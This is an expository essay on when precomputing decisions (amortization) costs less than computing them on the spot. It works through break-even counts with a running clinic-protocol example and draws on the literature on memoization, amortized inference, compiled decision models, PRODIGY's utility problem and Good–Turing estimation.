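# Computing decisions in advance or on the spot: when each is cheaper

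## Two ways to pay for a decision

An agent with many decisions to make can work out each one when it arises, or it can work out in advance how to handle a whole kind of decision, store the result, and apply it whenever a decision of that kind comes up. Working in advance takes a lot of effort at the start and little afterwards, while working on the spot takes no effort at the start but the full effort every time. Computer scientists, psychologists and legal scholars have all written about this choice, often under different names, and they share the question of when each approach takes less effort overall.

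Take a network of clinics. For any complaint that patients bring, the network can write a protocol, a sheet that lists the questions to ask, the tests to order and the treatment that follows from the answers. Or it can write nothing and leave its doctors to reason through each patient from the beginning. Suppose that the protocol for sore throats takes 1,000 minutes of senior doctors' time to write. Without it a doctor spends 11 minutes thinking about each sore throat; with it, 1 minute finding the right line and following it. (These are made-up round figures.)

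Writing the protocol is *amortization*, which means doing a computation once, in advance, and spreading that work over later uses of the result. Reasoning through each patient is *decision-time computation*, which means working out each decision when it arises, without reusing earlier results. A *decision type* is a set of situations that one stored answer or procedure handles well enough. Sore throats may form one type, or two if the network finds that a single sheet doesn't work well enough for both children and adults.

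The *up-front cost*, F, is the time it takes to prepare the answer for one decision type, here 1,000 minutes. The *decision-time cost*, c, is the time the doctor takes to make one decision from scratch (11 minutes), and the *reuse cost*, a, is the time the doctor takes to make one using the prepared answer (1 minute). The *saving per use*, s, is c − a, or 10 minutes. The *break-even count*, n\*, is F/s, the number of uses at which the total saving equals the up-front cost. For sore throats, n\* is 100 patients. By then the network has spent 1,100 minutes with the protocol and would have spent 1,100 without it, and every further patient saves 10 minutes.

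The *horizon*, N, is the number of decisions over which the network can recover its up-front costs. Let N be 1,000,000 consultations, after which new drugs and tests will have made the old sheets useless. N counts decisions of every type, while n\* counts uses of a single protocol. If only ninety patients in those million consultations have a particular disease, the protocol for it can recover its cost only from those ninety cases.

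*Coverage* is the share of decisions that fall under prepared types. If the network writes protocols for 20 of its 500 complaints, and those 20 bring in 700,000 of the million patients, its coverage is 70%, although it has prepared only 4% of the types. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next decision is of a type not yet seen, which for the clinics means a patient with something none of their doctors has met before. The *Zipf exponent*, α, describes how quickly frequency falls when types are ranked from most to least common and the type of rank i has probability proportional to i to the power of minus α. The tenth complaint is a tenth as common as the first if the exponent is 1, and a hundredth as common if it is 2. The *surprisal* of a type is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits, so a complaint that one patient in 8 has is 3 bits and one that one patient in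 1,024 has is 10. The *entropy*, H, is the average surprisal over all decisions and measures how spread out the caseload is.

The last term, the *amortization gap*, is the loss of decision quality from using a prepared answer instead of one computed for the case at hand. For example, the sore-throat sheet may be wrong for a patient who is pregnant, allergic to the usual antibiotic and already taking three other drugs, because the doctors who wrote it never examined her.

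In law, the same tradeoff appears in the choice to govern by rules. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, study the strategies that people and institutions adopt beforehand to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. They observe that a rule moves nearly all the work of deciding to an earlier stage, which may be worthwhile if that work is far less than the total work of deciding each case on the spot. A later version of *Second-Order Decisions* labels such cases "High-Low" and gives the handling of a health problem as an example. Rules also produce mistakes, because they cover some cases that their reasons don't apply to and miss others that their reasons do apply to. For example, a speed limit binds a careful driver who is rushing a friend to hospital. Such mistakes are the legal form of the amortization gap. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit rightly treat them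 separately from the effort of deciding, because a method like flipping a coin takes almost no effort before or during the decision but would be a bad way to run a clinic.

### Memoryless inference and reuse

A doctor who reasoned through every case from the beginning would spend 11 minutes on one sore throat and another 11 on an identical one. No doctor works this way, but many algorithms do. Inference algorithms take what someone has observed (symptoms, say) and return probabilities for what remains hidden (the disease). In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) write that almost all the widely used ones are *memoryless*, meaning that answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different queries. One merit of memorylessness is that no inference can interfere with another. A mistake may therefore affect only one case, instead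 of recurring every time someone uses a stored answer.

The opposite of memoryless inference is reuse, the simplest form of which predates the vocabulary of amortization. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program with a facility he called rote learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that programmers would now call it memoization, which means storing a computed answer and looking it up when the same input recurs. Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed building such a facility into a programming language so that programs would become more efficient with experience.

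Michie started from the idea that a mathematical function is distinct from both the procedure for computing it and a table of its values. Popplestone (1998) quotes the resulting proposal in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper. Every function would have a "rule part", which computes, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table, and the machine would use whichever was more expedient on each occasion. Each evaluation by rule would add an entry to the table. As a human example, Michie described a person who has to find highest common factors on demand and builds up a card index of the answers.

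The card index differs from the clinic's protocol in when the work is done. The person computes each answer when it is first needed, and the only extra work is writing the card and finding it again. For exact repeats, then, the work done in advance can be very small. The stored answers still take up space, and in one of Michie's examples, a function for factorials, the table holds at most 100 entries. He also allowed the rule to modify itself to agree better with the rote, which Popplestone reads as including something like data mining. This is a considerable step, since a rule fitted to stored answers can also give answers for inputs that are not in the table.

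Exact repeats are rare outside arithmetic. Gershman and Goodman give the example of vision, where the head and eyes move constantly, so the brain receives an endless series of slightly different images. A reasoner in that position needs to reuse work from one question on related ones. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman described this as the setting of *amortized inference*. People recognise words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds, although the inference seems to require a lot of computation. The three researchers suggested that people do not solve such problems from scratch each time. A person or robot facing many similar problems can shift part of the work to shared precomputation. They named medical diagnosis as one application.

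The paper's method works on a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, and with what probabilities. Such a network usually runs from causes to effects, as from disease to symptom, but diagnosis requires reasoning from effects back to causes. The algorithm learns these backward probabilities from cases already solved and uses them to propose likely explanations for the next one. A theorem in the paper shows that backward probabilities learned from solutions for one set of observations can also hold for other sets, so training done in advance can serve many different queries. In a test on a network of 120 variables, the learned method, when it proposed values for many variables at once, did worse than a standard untrained sampler after little training, but reached good answers sooner after more training.

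Gershman and Goodman brought the idea into psychology with experiments in which people's answers to a harder question depended on their earlier answers to an easier one. They also asked what to store, since keeping every inference may take too much memory. Reusing a complex inference saves more time, but storing it takes more memory, and it is not worth storing if it can be built from simpler stored inferences. Frequent inferences should take priority over rare ones. They left open how to balance these considerations. Researchers in artificial intelligence had already modeled part of the problem in a 1989 analysis of when to compile a decision in advance and when to compute it on the spot.

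The word "amortized" had spread well beyond inference by the time Amos published *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022). Amos traces the term to the statistical literature and says that researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and other subjects developed the same methods independently, without using the term. He defines amortized optimization as training a model to predict the solutions to a family of optimization problems that differ only in their context. For example, the problem of moving a robot's joints changes with the robot's current position and speed. The definition includes the probability distribution of contexts, so what counts as a good model depends on which problems will turn up and how often.

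For one model of handwritten digits, Amos reports that a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. He puts the speed-up at 25,000 times (the rounded timings give 20,000). This figure compares only c with a. It leaves out F, the computation needed to train the network, so we can't tell how many batches must be solved before training saves computation overall.

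### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, has named the two ways of making a decision, and many writers on AI safety now use his terms. In *direct optimisation*, the agent uses its computing power to search for the best response to the situation in front of it. The standard example is a chess program that builds a tree of possible moves and replies before each move. In *amortised optimisation*, the agent first learns a function from a collection of problems and their solutions, then handles a new problem by running that function once. The chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing, while Millidge estimates that a program that learns its moves from examples would need millions of games.

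The two methods can also reach different answers. Millidge argues that, with unlimited computing, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one finds the best prediction its data support, which may not be the best solution. On this view, part of the amortization gap remains however long the optimiser trains. But the argument assumes a fixed set of data. An agent that can use its computing to gather new experience may keep closing the gap, though this increases F.

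Millidge, Seth and colleagues drew a form of this distinction earlier in an academic paper, *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), using "iterative" for what Millidge later called direct. They classified reinforcement learning algorithms and found that planning, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to compare courses of action, is generally iterative. Learning a policy, a function that gives an action for every state, is generally amortised.

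The match usually holds, but it has exceptions. Some methods from control theory compute a new policy for each state. An agent could also learn to map a state directly to a whole sequence of actions, which would be an amortised plan. Millidge and colleagues knew of no standard algorithm that does this, but they compared such plans to the fixed action patterns that biologists describe in animals. A protocol that sets out an entire course of treatment at the first visit would also be an amortised plan.

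Millidge observes that almost all machine learning is amortised, but the systems that do optimise directly usually combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, searched ahead before each move, but it used learned networks to choose which moves to search and to judge positions without playing them to the end. Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which are more common and don't use the objective after training, from semi-amortised models, which do. A semi-amortised model may, for example, learn a good starting point and then improve it step by step for the case at hand. He says fully amortised models work best when solutions vary predictably with the context and the range of contexts is not too large. Even so, Marino, Piché and colleagues warn in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that a direct learned mapping from states to policies can give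 suboptimal results.

The mixture can also change with time. The system in *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on planning when it begins to learn and on a learned policy once it has collected enough data. People seem to do something similar, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important to them. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on Millidge's argument, treats direct and amortised optimisation as the ends of a spectrum. The law also has intermediate forms, such as the presumptions described by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, which settle a case in advance unless someone shows a good enough reason to reopen it. A sensible clinic would similarly write its protocols to say when staff should think a case through instead of following them.

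### A question of total cost

The network of clinics can write protocols for some cases and not others, so it has to choose which ones to write. It should aim to keep the total cost over the whole horizon low. That total includes the up-front cost of every protocol, the reuse cost for every patient a protocol covers, and the decision-time cost for everyone else. Where prepared answers are noticeably worse than fresh ones, it should also include the harm from the amortization gap.

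With F, c and a fixed, the answer depends on how the million patients divide among complaints, particularly on repetition, the tail and entropy. Repetition is how often a given type of complaint recurs. If the patients divide evenly into 1,000 types, each type occurs 1,000 times, which is ten times the break-even count, so every protocol is worth writing. If they divide evenly into 100,000 types, each occurs only 10 times and no protocol is worth writing. Most caseloads are less even and have a tail, a long list of complaints each too rare to justify a protocol. The share of all patients who have these complaints matters, and it may be 2% or half. Entropy measures the spread of the whole caseload as a single number, about 10 bits for the even division into 1,000 types and about 17 bits for the division into 100,000.

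## The basic cost model and its break-even count

Suppose the clinics' N patients divide evenly among k types of complaint, so that each type comes up N/k times. If the doctors reason through every case, they spend Nc minutes in total. If the network writes a protocol for every type, it spends kF minutes writing them and Na minutes following them. The protocols therefore save Ns − kF minutes, which is positive when Ns is greater than kF. Dividing both sides by ks shows that the protocols save time when each type comes up more than F/s times, which is the break-even count n\*.

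In the running example, F is 1,000 minutes, c is 11, a is 1 and N is a million. Reasoning through every case takes 11 million minutes however many types there are, but the time needed for preparing depends heavily on k.

| Types (k) | Patients per type | Writing (minutes) | Following (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Average per patient (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 million | 1 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 |
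| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 million | 1 million | 11 million | 11 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 million | 1 million | 101 million | 101 |

The crossover lies at 10,000 types, where each type has exactly 100 patients and the two methods cost the same.

The network gains nothing by writing protocols for only some of these types. Each protocol adds F minutes of writing and removes sN/k minutes of thinking, whatever the network does about the other complaints, so if one is worth writing then all of them are. (With an uneven caseload it has to make the comparison type by type.)

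A network that never writes protocols can waste at most Ns, or 10 million minutes, because protocols could never save more than that. Always writing them wastes 90 million minutes if there are 100,000 types, and another 1,000 minutes for each further type. So if the network doesn't know how varied its patients are, reasoning case by case is the safer policy, though not necessarily the better one on average.

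The last column also shows how much a speed-up that leaves out F, like the one Amos reports, can exaggerate the benefit of preparation. A doctor with a protocol works 11 times as fast as one without. But with 1,000 patients per type, the network as a whole works only 5.5 times as fast, because it spends half its time writing protocols. It needs 10,000 patients per type to work 10 times as fast, and it never reaches 11.

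### Memory and ignored evidence

In this model, a prepared answer takes up no space and is as good as a fresh one. Researchers in artificial intelligence dropped both simplifications in the 1980s, when many of their colleagues were building agents that used stored responses instead of deliberating. In *The Compilation of Decision Models*, Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989) complained that most of this work had no foundation in decision theory, and set out to calculate when storing responses, which they called compiling, is worthwhile.

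Heckerman and colleagues consider a system that must decide whether to act on a hypothesis that is either true or false, for example that a patient is having a heart attack. The system can't observe directly whether the hypothesis is true, but it has m pieces of evidence, each present or absent. Each piece has a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that observation's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Heckerman and colleagues assume that the pieces are independent given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, so their weights add. The system should act if the sum exceeds a threshold, which depends on how likely the hypothesis was before the evidence and how sure one must be for acting to be better than not acting.

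A system that computes adds up all m weights when the patient arrives. A system that compiles uses only n of the m pieces. Its designers work out the right action for every combination of those n beforehand and store it in a table. Since each piece is either present or absent, the table has 2^n entries.

To compare the two, Heckerman and colleagues define the *net inferential value* of a system, which is what it is worth over its whole life:

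NIV = r × (EV − PC) − MC

EV is the expected value of the system's recommendation in a single case. PC is the cost of the delay while the system processes that case. MC is the cost of the system's memory, assumed to be proportional to m for computing and to 2^n for compiling. The delay cost grows in proportion to the number of pieces processed, at a lower rate for a table than for a calculation. It can also depend on whether the hypothesis is true, because a minute's delay matters more to someone who is having a heart attack.

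The factor r converts the value of one case into the present value of all the cases the system will handle. It plays the same role as N in the simpler model, except that it can discount the future. If the clinics value later savings less than present effort, so that a million consultations count as only 600,000 of today's, the crossover falls from 10,000 types to 6,000.

Setting the two net values equal and solving for r gives a break-even count of the same form as F/s. The numerator is the extra memory that compiling needs, and the denominator is the delay saved per case minus the value lost per case by ignoring evidence. This lost value is the amortization gap, and it can change the result a great deal. Suppose that following the sore-throat sheet instead of thinking does the average patient harm equal in value to 5 minutes of a doctor's time. The net saving is then 5 minutes instead of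 10, and n\* is 200. If the harm is equal to 10 minutes or more, the sheet never breaks even, no matter how many sore throats the clinics see.

The formula omits the work of filling in the table, which also has to be done 2^n times. Including it would raise the up-front total further.

Heckerman and colleagues suggest that designers choose the n pieces one at a time, because trying every subset would take too long. At each step the designers add the piece that raises the net value most, and they stop when no addition raises it. This greedy method can stop too early, so the paper recommends looking a few steps past the point where the value begins to fall. The designers then compare the resulting table with plain computing and keep the better of the two.

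Each added piece doubles the number of entries in the table. The seventeenth adds 65,536 entries, as many as the first sixteen needed. So if all pieces were equally informative, a system would have to serve twice as many cases to justify each further piece. In practice the best pieces go in first and later ones add less, so even doubling the caseload may not justify the next piece.

The number of pieces of evidence a good table needs depends on how strong they are. Heckerman and colleagues calculated this number for several hypothetical patterns of evidence, without using data from real diagnoses. When a few pieces are strong, so that uncertainty is low, a table built on about 16 pieces loses less than 1% of the value of computing with all the evidence. When most pieces are weak and uncertainty is high, it takes about 50 to keep the loss to 1%.

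At one bit per entry, the 16-piece table takes up 8 kilobytes, while the 50-piece table needs 2^50 bits, or about 140 terabytes. A machine that filled in a billion entries a second would take 13 days to complete the larger table. A million patients would use each entry of the smaller table 15 times on average, but would use fewer than one in a billion entries of the larger one. So a decision that depends on a few strong signs is a good candidate for compiling, while one that depends on many weak ones is better computed on the spot, even if both are made equally often.

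A full table wastes memory because it has a separate entry for every combination, including those that differ only in something irrelevant. Heckerman and colleagues also consider trees. In their example, the system acts at once if one sign is present. If that sign is absent, the system checks a second, and it checks a third only if the second is present. The memory a tree needs depends on how many branches it has.

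Lehner and Sadigh (1993) studied these trees in *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* because they wanted procedures that people could carry out under time pressure, particularly in military command, where many think it unwise to leave life-and-death decisions to machines. Their algorithm starts with a single default decision for all cases. It then repeatedly finds the default that would benefit most from one more question, and replaces it with that question and a new default for each answer. The benefit of a question is the improvement it brings when someone reaches that point, multiplied by the probability of reaching it. A branch that few cases reach therefore tends to keep its crude default. This applies the break-even comparison to the lines of a single protocol instead of to whole protocols. The greedy method is not guaranteed to find the best tree, since a question that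 looked useful early on may become redundant once two later questions are added.

### The cost of finding the right answer

The reuse cost a can rise with the number of types stored, although the basic model treats it as a constant. A doctor with only one protocol finds it immediately, but a doctor with 10,000 has to search, and may search for some time before discovering that none fits.

The best-known study of this problem concerns PRODIGY, a planning program that Steven Minton and others developed in the 1980s. PRODIGY solved problems by searching through possible steps, and it learned rules for which steps to prefer or reject. After solving a problem, it worked out why a particular choice had succeeded or failed and generalised the explanation into a rule for similar situations, a method called *explanation-based learning*. Before each later choice, it had to test which rules applied.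 *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that, for the method to succeed, the cumulative benefit of applying the rules must outweigh the cumulative computation needed to test whether they apply.

The condition can easily fail, which Minton called the *utility problem*. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* explains that a program can then take longer to solve problems after learning than before. A single rule may be very slow to test, or the program may accumulate so many quick ones that testing them all takes too long.

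Minton's remedy was to track the utility of each rule. According to Holder (1990), PRODIGY kept estimates of how much time a rule saved when it applied, how often it applied, and how long it took to match against the current situation. The rule's utility was the time saved multiplied by the frequency, minus the matching time. If the utility became negative, PRODIGY stopped using the rule. Only the saving is multiplied by the frequency, because PRODIGY has to match the rule every time it checks, whether or not the rule applies.

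In the clinic example, suppose the doctor leafs through all the protocols before each consultation, at 0.001 minutes (0.06 seconds) per sheet. With 1,000 sheets, this adds 1 minute to every consultation, so the total time rises from 2 million minutes to 3 million, still much less than 11 million. But over a million consultations, each sheet now takes 1,000 minutes of leafing as well as 1,000 minutes of writing, so the crossover falls from 10,000 types to 5,000.

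Adding patients raises the crossover much less than it does in the basic model. With ten million patients, the crossover is 100,000 types in the basic model but about 9,100 with leafing, and with leafing it can never exceed 10,000, however long the horizon. At 10,000 equally common types, a given sheet applies to one patient in 10,000 and saves 10 minutes, or an average of 0.001 minutes per patient, which is exactly the time it takes to leaf past it. Because a sheet is written only once but adds to the matching time for every patient, a type that makes up too small a share of all patients isn't worth a sheet, however many times it recurs.

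How serious this problem is depends on how matching works. An alphabetical index would spare the doctors most of the leafing, and a computer can look up an exact repeat in a large table almost instantly. The problem is worst for general rules. They are useful because they cover situations that are not identical, but this also means the program has to test whether they apply instead of looking up an exact match.

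In a review of Minton's book, Zito-Wolf (1991) summarises Minton's experiments with PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot among rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, and nearly as fast as with hand-written rules. Discarding bad rules and compressing the good ones to make them quicker to test were both critical to this result.

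The discarded 80% also took time to produce. If the clinics had to throw away four protocols for every one they kept, each useful protocol would in effect take 5,000 minutes, and n\* would rise from 100 to 500. Zito-Wolf had a different worry about the speed-up. Rules that cut the number of options at every step of a search should save disproportionately more on larger problems, but he could not see this clearly in the data, so it is hard to say how PRODIGY's savings would have grown on harder tasks.

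The same pattern appears in robotics. Language models can plan the movements of several robot arms working together, but they are slow and normally start from scratch even when a task closely resembles an earlier one. In *MeCo*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores successful plans and, when a new task is similar enough to an earlier one, adapts the old plan without calling the language model. They tested it in simulation on six tasks, varying the number of stored plans.

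For packing groceries, planning time fell as the store grew, then rose once it held more than 30 plans. For four other tasks, it kept falling and then levelled off. The results differ because the system judges similarity differently. In those four tasks, the robots mostly keep out of each other's way, so the system only has to check that each object lies in the same region of the table as before. When packing groceries, the robots share a crowded space, so the system has to check how much of each old path they can still follow without a collision. Wang and colleagues capped the store at 30 plans for groceries and 700 for making sandwiches, a task with nearly 1,000 scenarios.

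Their other results fit this account. On randomly generated tasks, reuse cut planning time by 78% for sandwiches but only 5% for groceries, where searching the store took up most of the time that reuse saved. When they chose tasks that resembled nothing in the store, planning took about 6% longer than with no store, because the system spent time on matching without saving any.

The best size for the store of plans also depends on which cost one wants to reduce. Past a certain size, a larger store made planning time for groceries rise again but still reduced use of the language model. Someone paying by the word for the model would therefore keep more plans than someone who wants the robots to start sooner.

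### Harder decisions with longer answers

In the basic model, it makes sense to prepare first for the decisions that take longest to work out on the spot, provided F stays the same. Suppose a complaint needs 21 minutes of thought instead of 11, and still takes 1 minute with a protocol. Each use then saves 20 minutes, so if the protocol takes the usual 1,000 minutes to write, n\* falls from 100 to 50. But a complicated complaint probably needs a complicated protocol. If it takes 2,000 minutes to write, n\* is 100 again.

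In *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) prove a result of this kind for systems that answer queries by logical inference. Such a system stores m facts, or premises, and derives further statements from them. The *derivation depth* of a statement, d, is roughly the number of steps needed to derive it from the premises. The system can derive a statement every time someone asks for it, taking d steps each time, or it can derive the statement once and cache it by adding it to the premises, which reduces its depth to zero.

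Let ρ be the number of inference steps we treat as equivalent to storing one bit, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of the statement for someone who already has the premises. Caching then takes the equivalent of ρK steps up front for storage, plus d steps for the first derivation. Each later use saves d steps, less a few for looking the statement up. If we ignore the lookup, the break-even count is (ρK + d)/d. When ρ = 0 this is 1, so caching saves steps from the second use onwards, as with Michie's card index of highest common factors.

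When storage isn't free, the outcome depends on how K grows with d. Each step of a derivation applies a rule to a few items from a pool that contains the m premises and the conclusions reached so far. Naming one of these items takes about log₂(m + d) bits, so writing down the whole derivation takes about d × log₂(m + d) bits. K can't be much larger than that, because the derivation is one way of describing the statement. When a great many different statements lie at the same depth, K can't be much smaller for most of them either, because there are too few short descriptions to give each statement its own.

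So K is roughly proportional to the depth d, and dividing K by d in the break-even count nearly cancels the depth. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the critical access frequency, the number of requests at which caching and deriving roughly break even, is on the order of ρ log(m + d). It depends on the price of storage and, weakly, on the size of the pool, but hardly at all on how difficult the statement is to derive.

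An example with round numbers shows how depth cancels out of the break-even count. Suppose there are a million premises, so naming one takes about 20 bits. Suppose also that each step names a single item and that one bit of storage is equivalent to 5 steps. A statement 100 steps deep then takes about 2,000 bits to describe. Caching it requires storage equivalent to 10,000 steps plus 100 steps of derivation, and saves 100 steps per use, so it breaks even after 101 uses. For a statement 1,000 steps deep, the storage, the derivation and the saving per use are all ten times as large, so the break-even count is again 101. After that, the deeper statement saves ten times as much per use, but it also occupies ten times the space, so its depth is no reason to favor it when storage is limited.

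The theorem holds only under several conditions. The depth must be within a constant factor of the number of steps in the shortest sequential derivation, a property that Qiu and colleagues call serializability. Bushy derivations, which have few levels but many steps on each, lack this property. There must also be enough different statements for each amount of computation (richness), and the statement being derived must have no description much shorter than its derivation (incompressibility). Describing the statement must take far more information than naming a single premise, and d must be neither very small nor very large compared with m. Even then, the theorem gives only how fast the critical frequency grows, not an exact count.

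Incompressibility is the condition most likely to fail for ordinary decisions. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a theory whose consequences form a single chain, with one statement at each depth. The statement at depth 1,000 takes 1,000 steps to derive, but describing it by its position in the chain takes only about 10 bits. At the same rate of 5 steps per bit, deriving and caching it takes 1,050 steps, so caching saves steps by the second use. In a case like this, harder decisions do have lower break-even counts.

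Many practical decisions lie between the two. A surgeon may deliberate for an hour over whether to operate and reach a yes-or-no answer. But to reuse that answer, the hospital must also record which patients it applies to, and that record may be long. We should therefore compare the work a stored answer saves with the length of the whole record, including the description of the situations it fits.

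### Premises of the model

The break-even count rests on some premises that are often false. One is that costs are additive, so that a planner can judge each rule without looking at the others. *COMPOSER*, which presents a successor to PRODIGY's method of selecting rules, defines a rule's usefulness relative to the planner that adopts it, so the usefulness can change as the planner gains other rules. Two rules that prevent the same mistake, for example, are worth little more together than either is alone. This sort of interference also affected PRODIGY's own estimates. Zito-Wolf notes that the program could credit ineffective rules with some of the savings that good rules would have made, and so misjudge both.

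Caching two answers together can save more than the sum of what each would save alone. Suppose that a conclusion follows in one step from two premises, each of which takes ten steps to derive. Qiu and colleagues define the depth of a conclusion as one more than that of its deepest premise, so here it is 11. Caching only one premise leaves the depth at 11, but caching both reduces it to 1. A planner who considered the premises one at a time would cache neither. Qiu and colleagues' method for filling a limited store achieves at least about 63% of the best possible saving, but this depends on each addition saving less as the store fills up, which they acknowledge is an assumption about the workload.

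The model also assumes that the frequencies are known, but the network has to decide whether to write a protocol before it has seen the patients who would use it. PRODIGY and the robot planners only partly avoided this difficulty. They counted how often each stored item was useful and dropped the ones that weren't, but only after doing the work of producing them.

The model also requires answers to stay correct for the whole horizon. If a new test makes a protocol obsolete after 50 patients, the network has recovered 500 of its 1,000 minutes and loses the other 500, even if it was right to expect 1,000 patients of that type.

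The last premise, that stored and fresh decisions are equally good, can fail in either direction. The tables that Heckerman and colleagues describe do worse than fresh computation because they ignore evidence. In the robot experiments, reusing plans raised the average success rate on random tasks by about 29%. Wang and colleagues stored only plans that had already worked and rejected those with too many steps, whereas a fresh plan from the language model often failed. Similarly, a protocol that senior doctors wrote carefully may well be better than what a tired junior doctor works out on the spot. The amortization gap is then negative, and the protocol can be worth writing even if it saves no time.

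## How often decisions repeat

When patients divide evenly among complaints, the network can decide with one comparison whether to write every protocol or none. Real caseloads are uneven, so the network has to compare separately for each complaint. If a patient has complaint i with probability p_i, the network can expect N × p_i patients with that complaint over the horizon. A protocol for it saves N × p_i × s minutes and takes F minutes to write, so it is worth writing when N × p_i is greater than the break-even count, n\*. With a million patients and a break-even count of 100, the network should write a protocol for every complaint that more than one patient in 10,000 has, and for no others.

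This rule also keeps the number of protocols the network needs below 10,000, even if patients could have millions of different complaints. The probabilities of all the complaints add up to 1, so fewer than 10,000 of them can each affect more than one patient in 10,000.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose 100 common complaints bring in half of the million patients, 5,000 each, and a million rare complaints share the other half. Each common complaint is far above the break-even count, and protocols for all 100 take 100,000 minutes to write and save 5 million. Deciding by the average would miss this saving, because the average is about one patient per complaint, a hundredth of the break-even count.

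| Protocols written | Writing (minutes) | Following (minutes) | Thinking afresh (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 11 million | 11 million |
| The 100 common ones | 0.1 million | 0.5 million | 5.5 million | 6.1 million |
| All 1,000,100 | 1,000.1 million | 1 million | 0 | 1,001.1 million |

The average can also make protocols look worthwhile when most of them are not. For example, 1,000 complaints could average 1,000 patients each, ten times the break-even count, with one complaint bringing in 950,050 patients and the other 999 bringing in 50 each. Only one protocol would then be worth writing, and a network that wrote all 1,000 would spend about half a million minutes more than it had to.

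The average is misleading because it gives a complaint that affects one patient in two million the same weight as a complaint that affects one in 200. Coverage counts patients instead of complaints, so the total saving is coverage × N × s, minus F for each protocol written. In the example with 100 common complaints, that is 5 million minutes minus 100,000.

The up-front work may also differ between types. Yahoo's patent *System and method for caching posting lists* deals with this problem in search engines. For every word, a search engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it, and it answers queries faster if the lists it needs are already in fast memory. That memory is limited, and some lists are far longer than others. The method divides the number of past queries that contain a word by the length of the word's list, then fills the memory in order of this ratio, highest first. A word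 that appears in 50 queries and on 10,000 pages therefore gets a place before a word that appears in 1,000 queries and on a million pages. If the clinics' senior doctors had too little time to write every worthwhile protocol, the clinics could rank protocols the same way, by expected saving per minute of writing.

### The number of distinct types

A network that didn't know which complaints were common might write a protocol for each one the first time it came up. It would then write as many protocols as there are distinct complaints among its patients. The chance that none of N patients has complaint i is (1 − p_i)^N, so the chance that at least one has it is 1 minus that. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of distinct types:

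E(K) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

In the example above, the doctors will almost certainly see all 100 common complaints. Each of the million rare complaints has an expected count of 0.5 and about a 39% chance of appearing at least once, so the doctors will see roughly 393,000 of them. Writing a protocol for every complaint the first time it appears would take about 394 million minutes.

How this number grows with N depends on whether the set of types is closed or open-ended. A closed set has a fixed number of types, so the number seen levels off once the doctors have seen nearly all of them. With 1,000 equally common types of complaint, they see about 632 among the first 1,000 patients and about 993 among the first 5,000.

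In an open-ended set, the number of distinct types keeps rising, but it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, N, provided each type's probability stays fixed. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives a short proof. The J most common types can add at most J to the count. The rest can add at most one new type each time one of them comes up, so on average they add no more than N times their combined probability. We can bring that probability as close to zero as we like by making J large enough, so the number of distinct types per decision must fall towards zero as N grows.

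Apart from this, the growth can take almost any form. If each complaint is half as common as the one before, the doctors meet only about 20 kinds among a million patients, and ten times as many patients would add only three or four more. If frequencies follow a power law with a Zipf exponent above 1, the count grows roughly as N^β, where β is 1 divided by that exponent. Linguists call this Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words in a text increases with its length. The mathematician Samuel Karlin first studied these growth rates systematically in 1967. He also proved that the ratio of the actual to the expected count approaches 1 as N grows, so a planner with a long enough run of decisions can rely on the formula.

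Because of the slowdown, even preparing an answer for every type when it first appears eventually takes less work than computing each answer afresh, provided the answers stay valid. This happens once the average number of uses per type met so far passes n\*, which can take a very long time. If the number of types met in N decisions is N^0.5, the average passes 100 after 10,000 decisions. If it is N^0.9, the average passes 100 only after 10^20 decisions, more than any network of clinics will ever make.

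Over a given horizon, a large closed set may be hard to tell from an open-ended one. The million rare complaints form a closed set, but after a million patients the doctors have seen fewer than half of the complaints and keep meeting new ones. Gnedin and colleagues note that models with infinitely many types can approximate sampling from a large finite population.

### Estimating the missing mass

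The network can't add up the probabilities of complaints it has never seen, because it doesn't know what they are. But it can estimate their total probability, called the missing mass, from its own records. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use the same idea to estimate how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variation.

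The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of decisions seen. Suppose the clinics have records of 1,000 patients with 150 different complaints, 60 of which appear only once. The estimate is 60/1,000, so the next patient has about a 6% chance of bringing a complaint new to the doctors.

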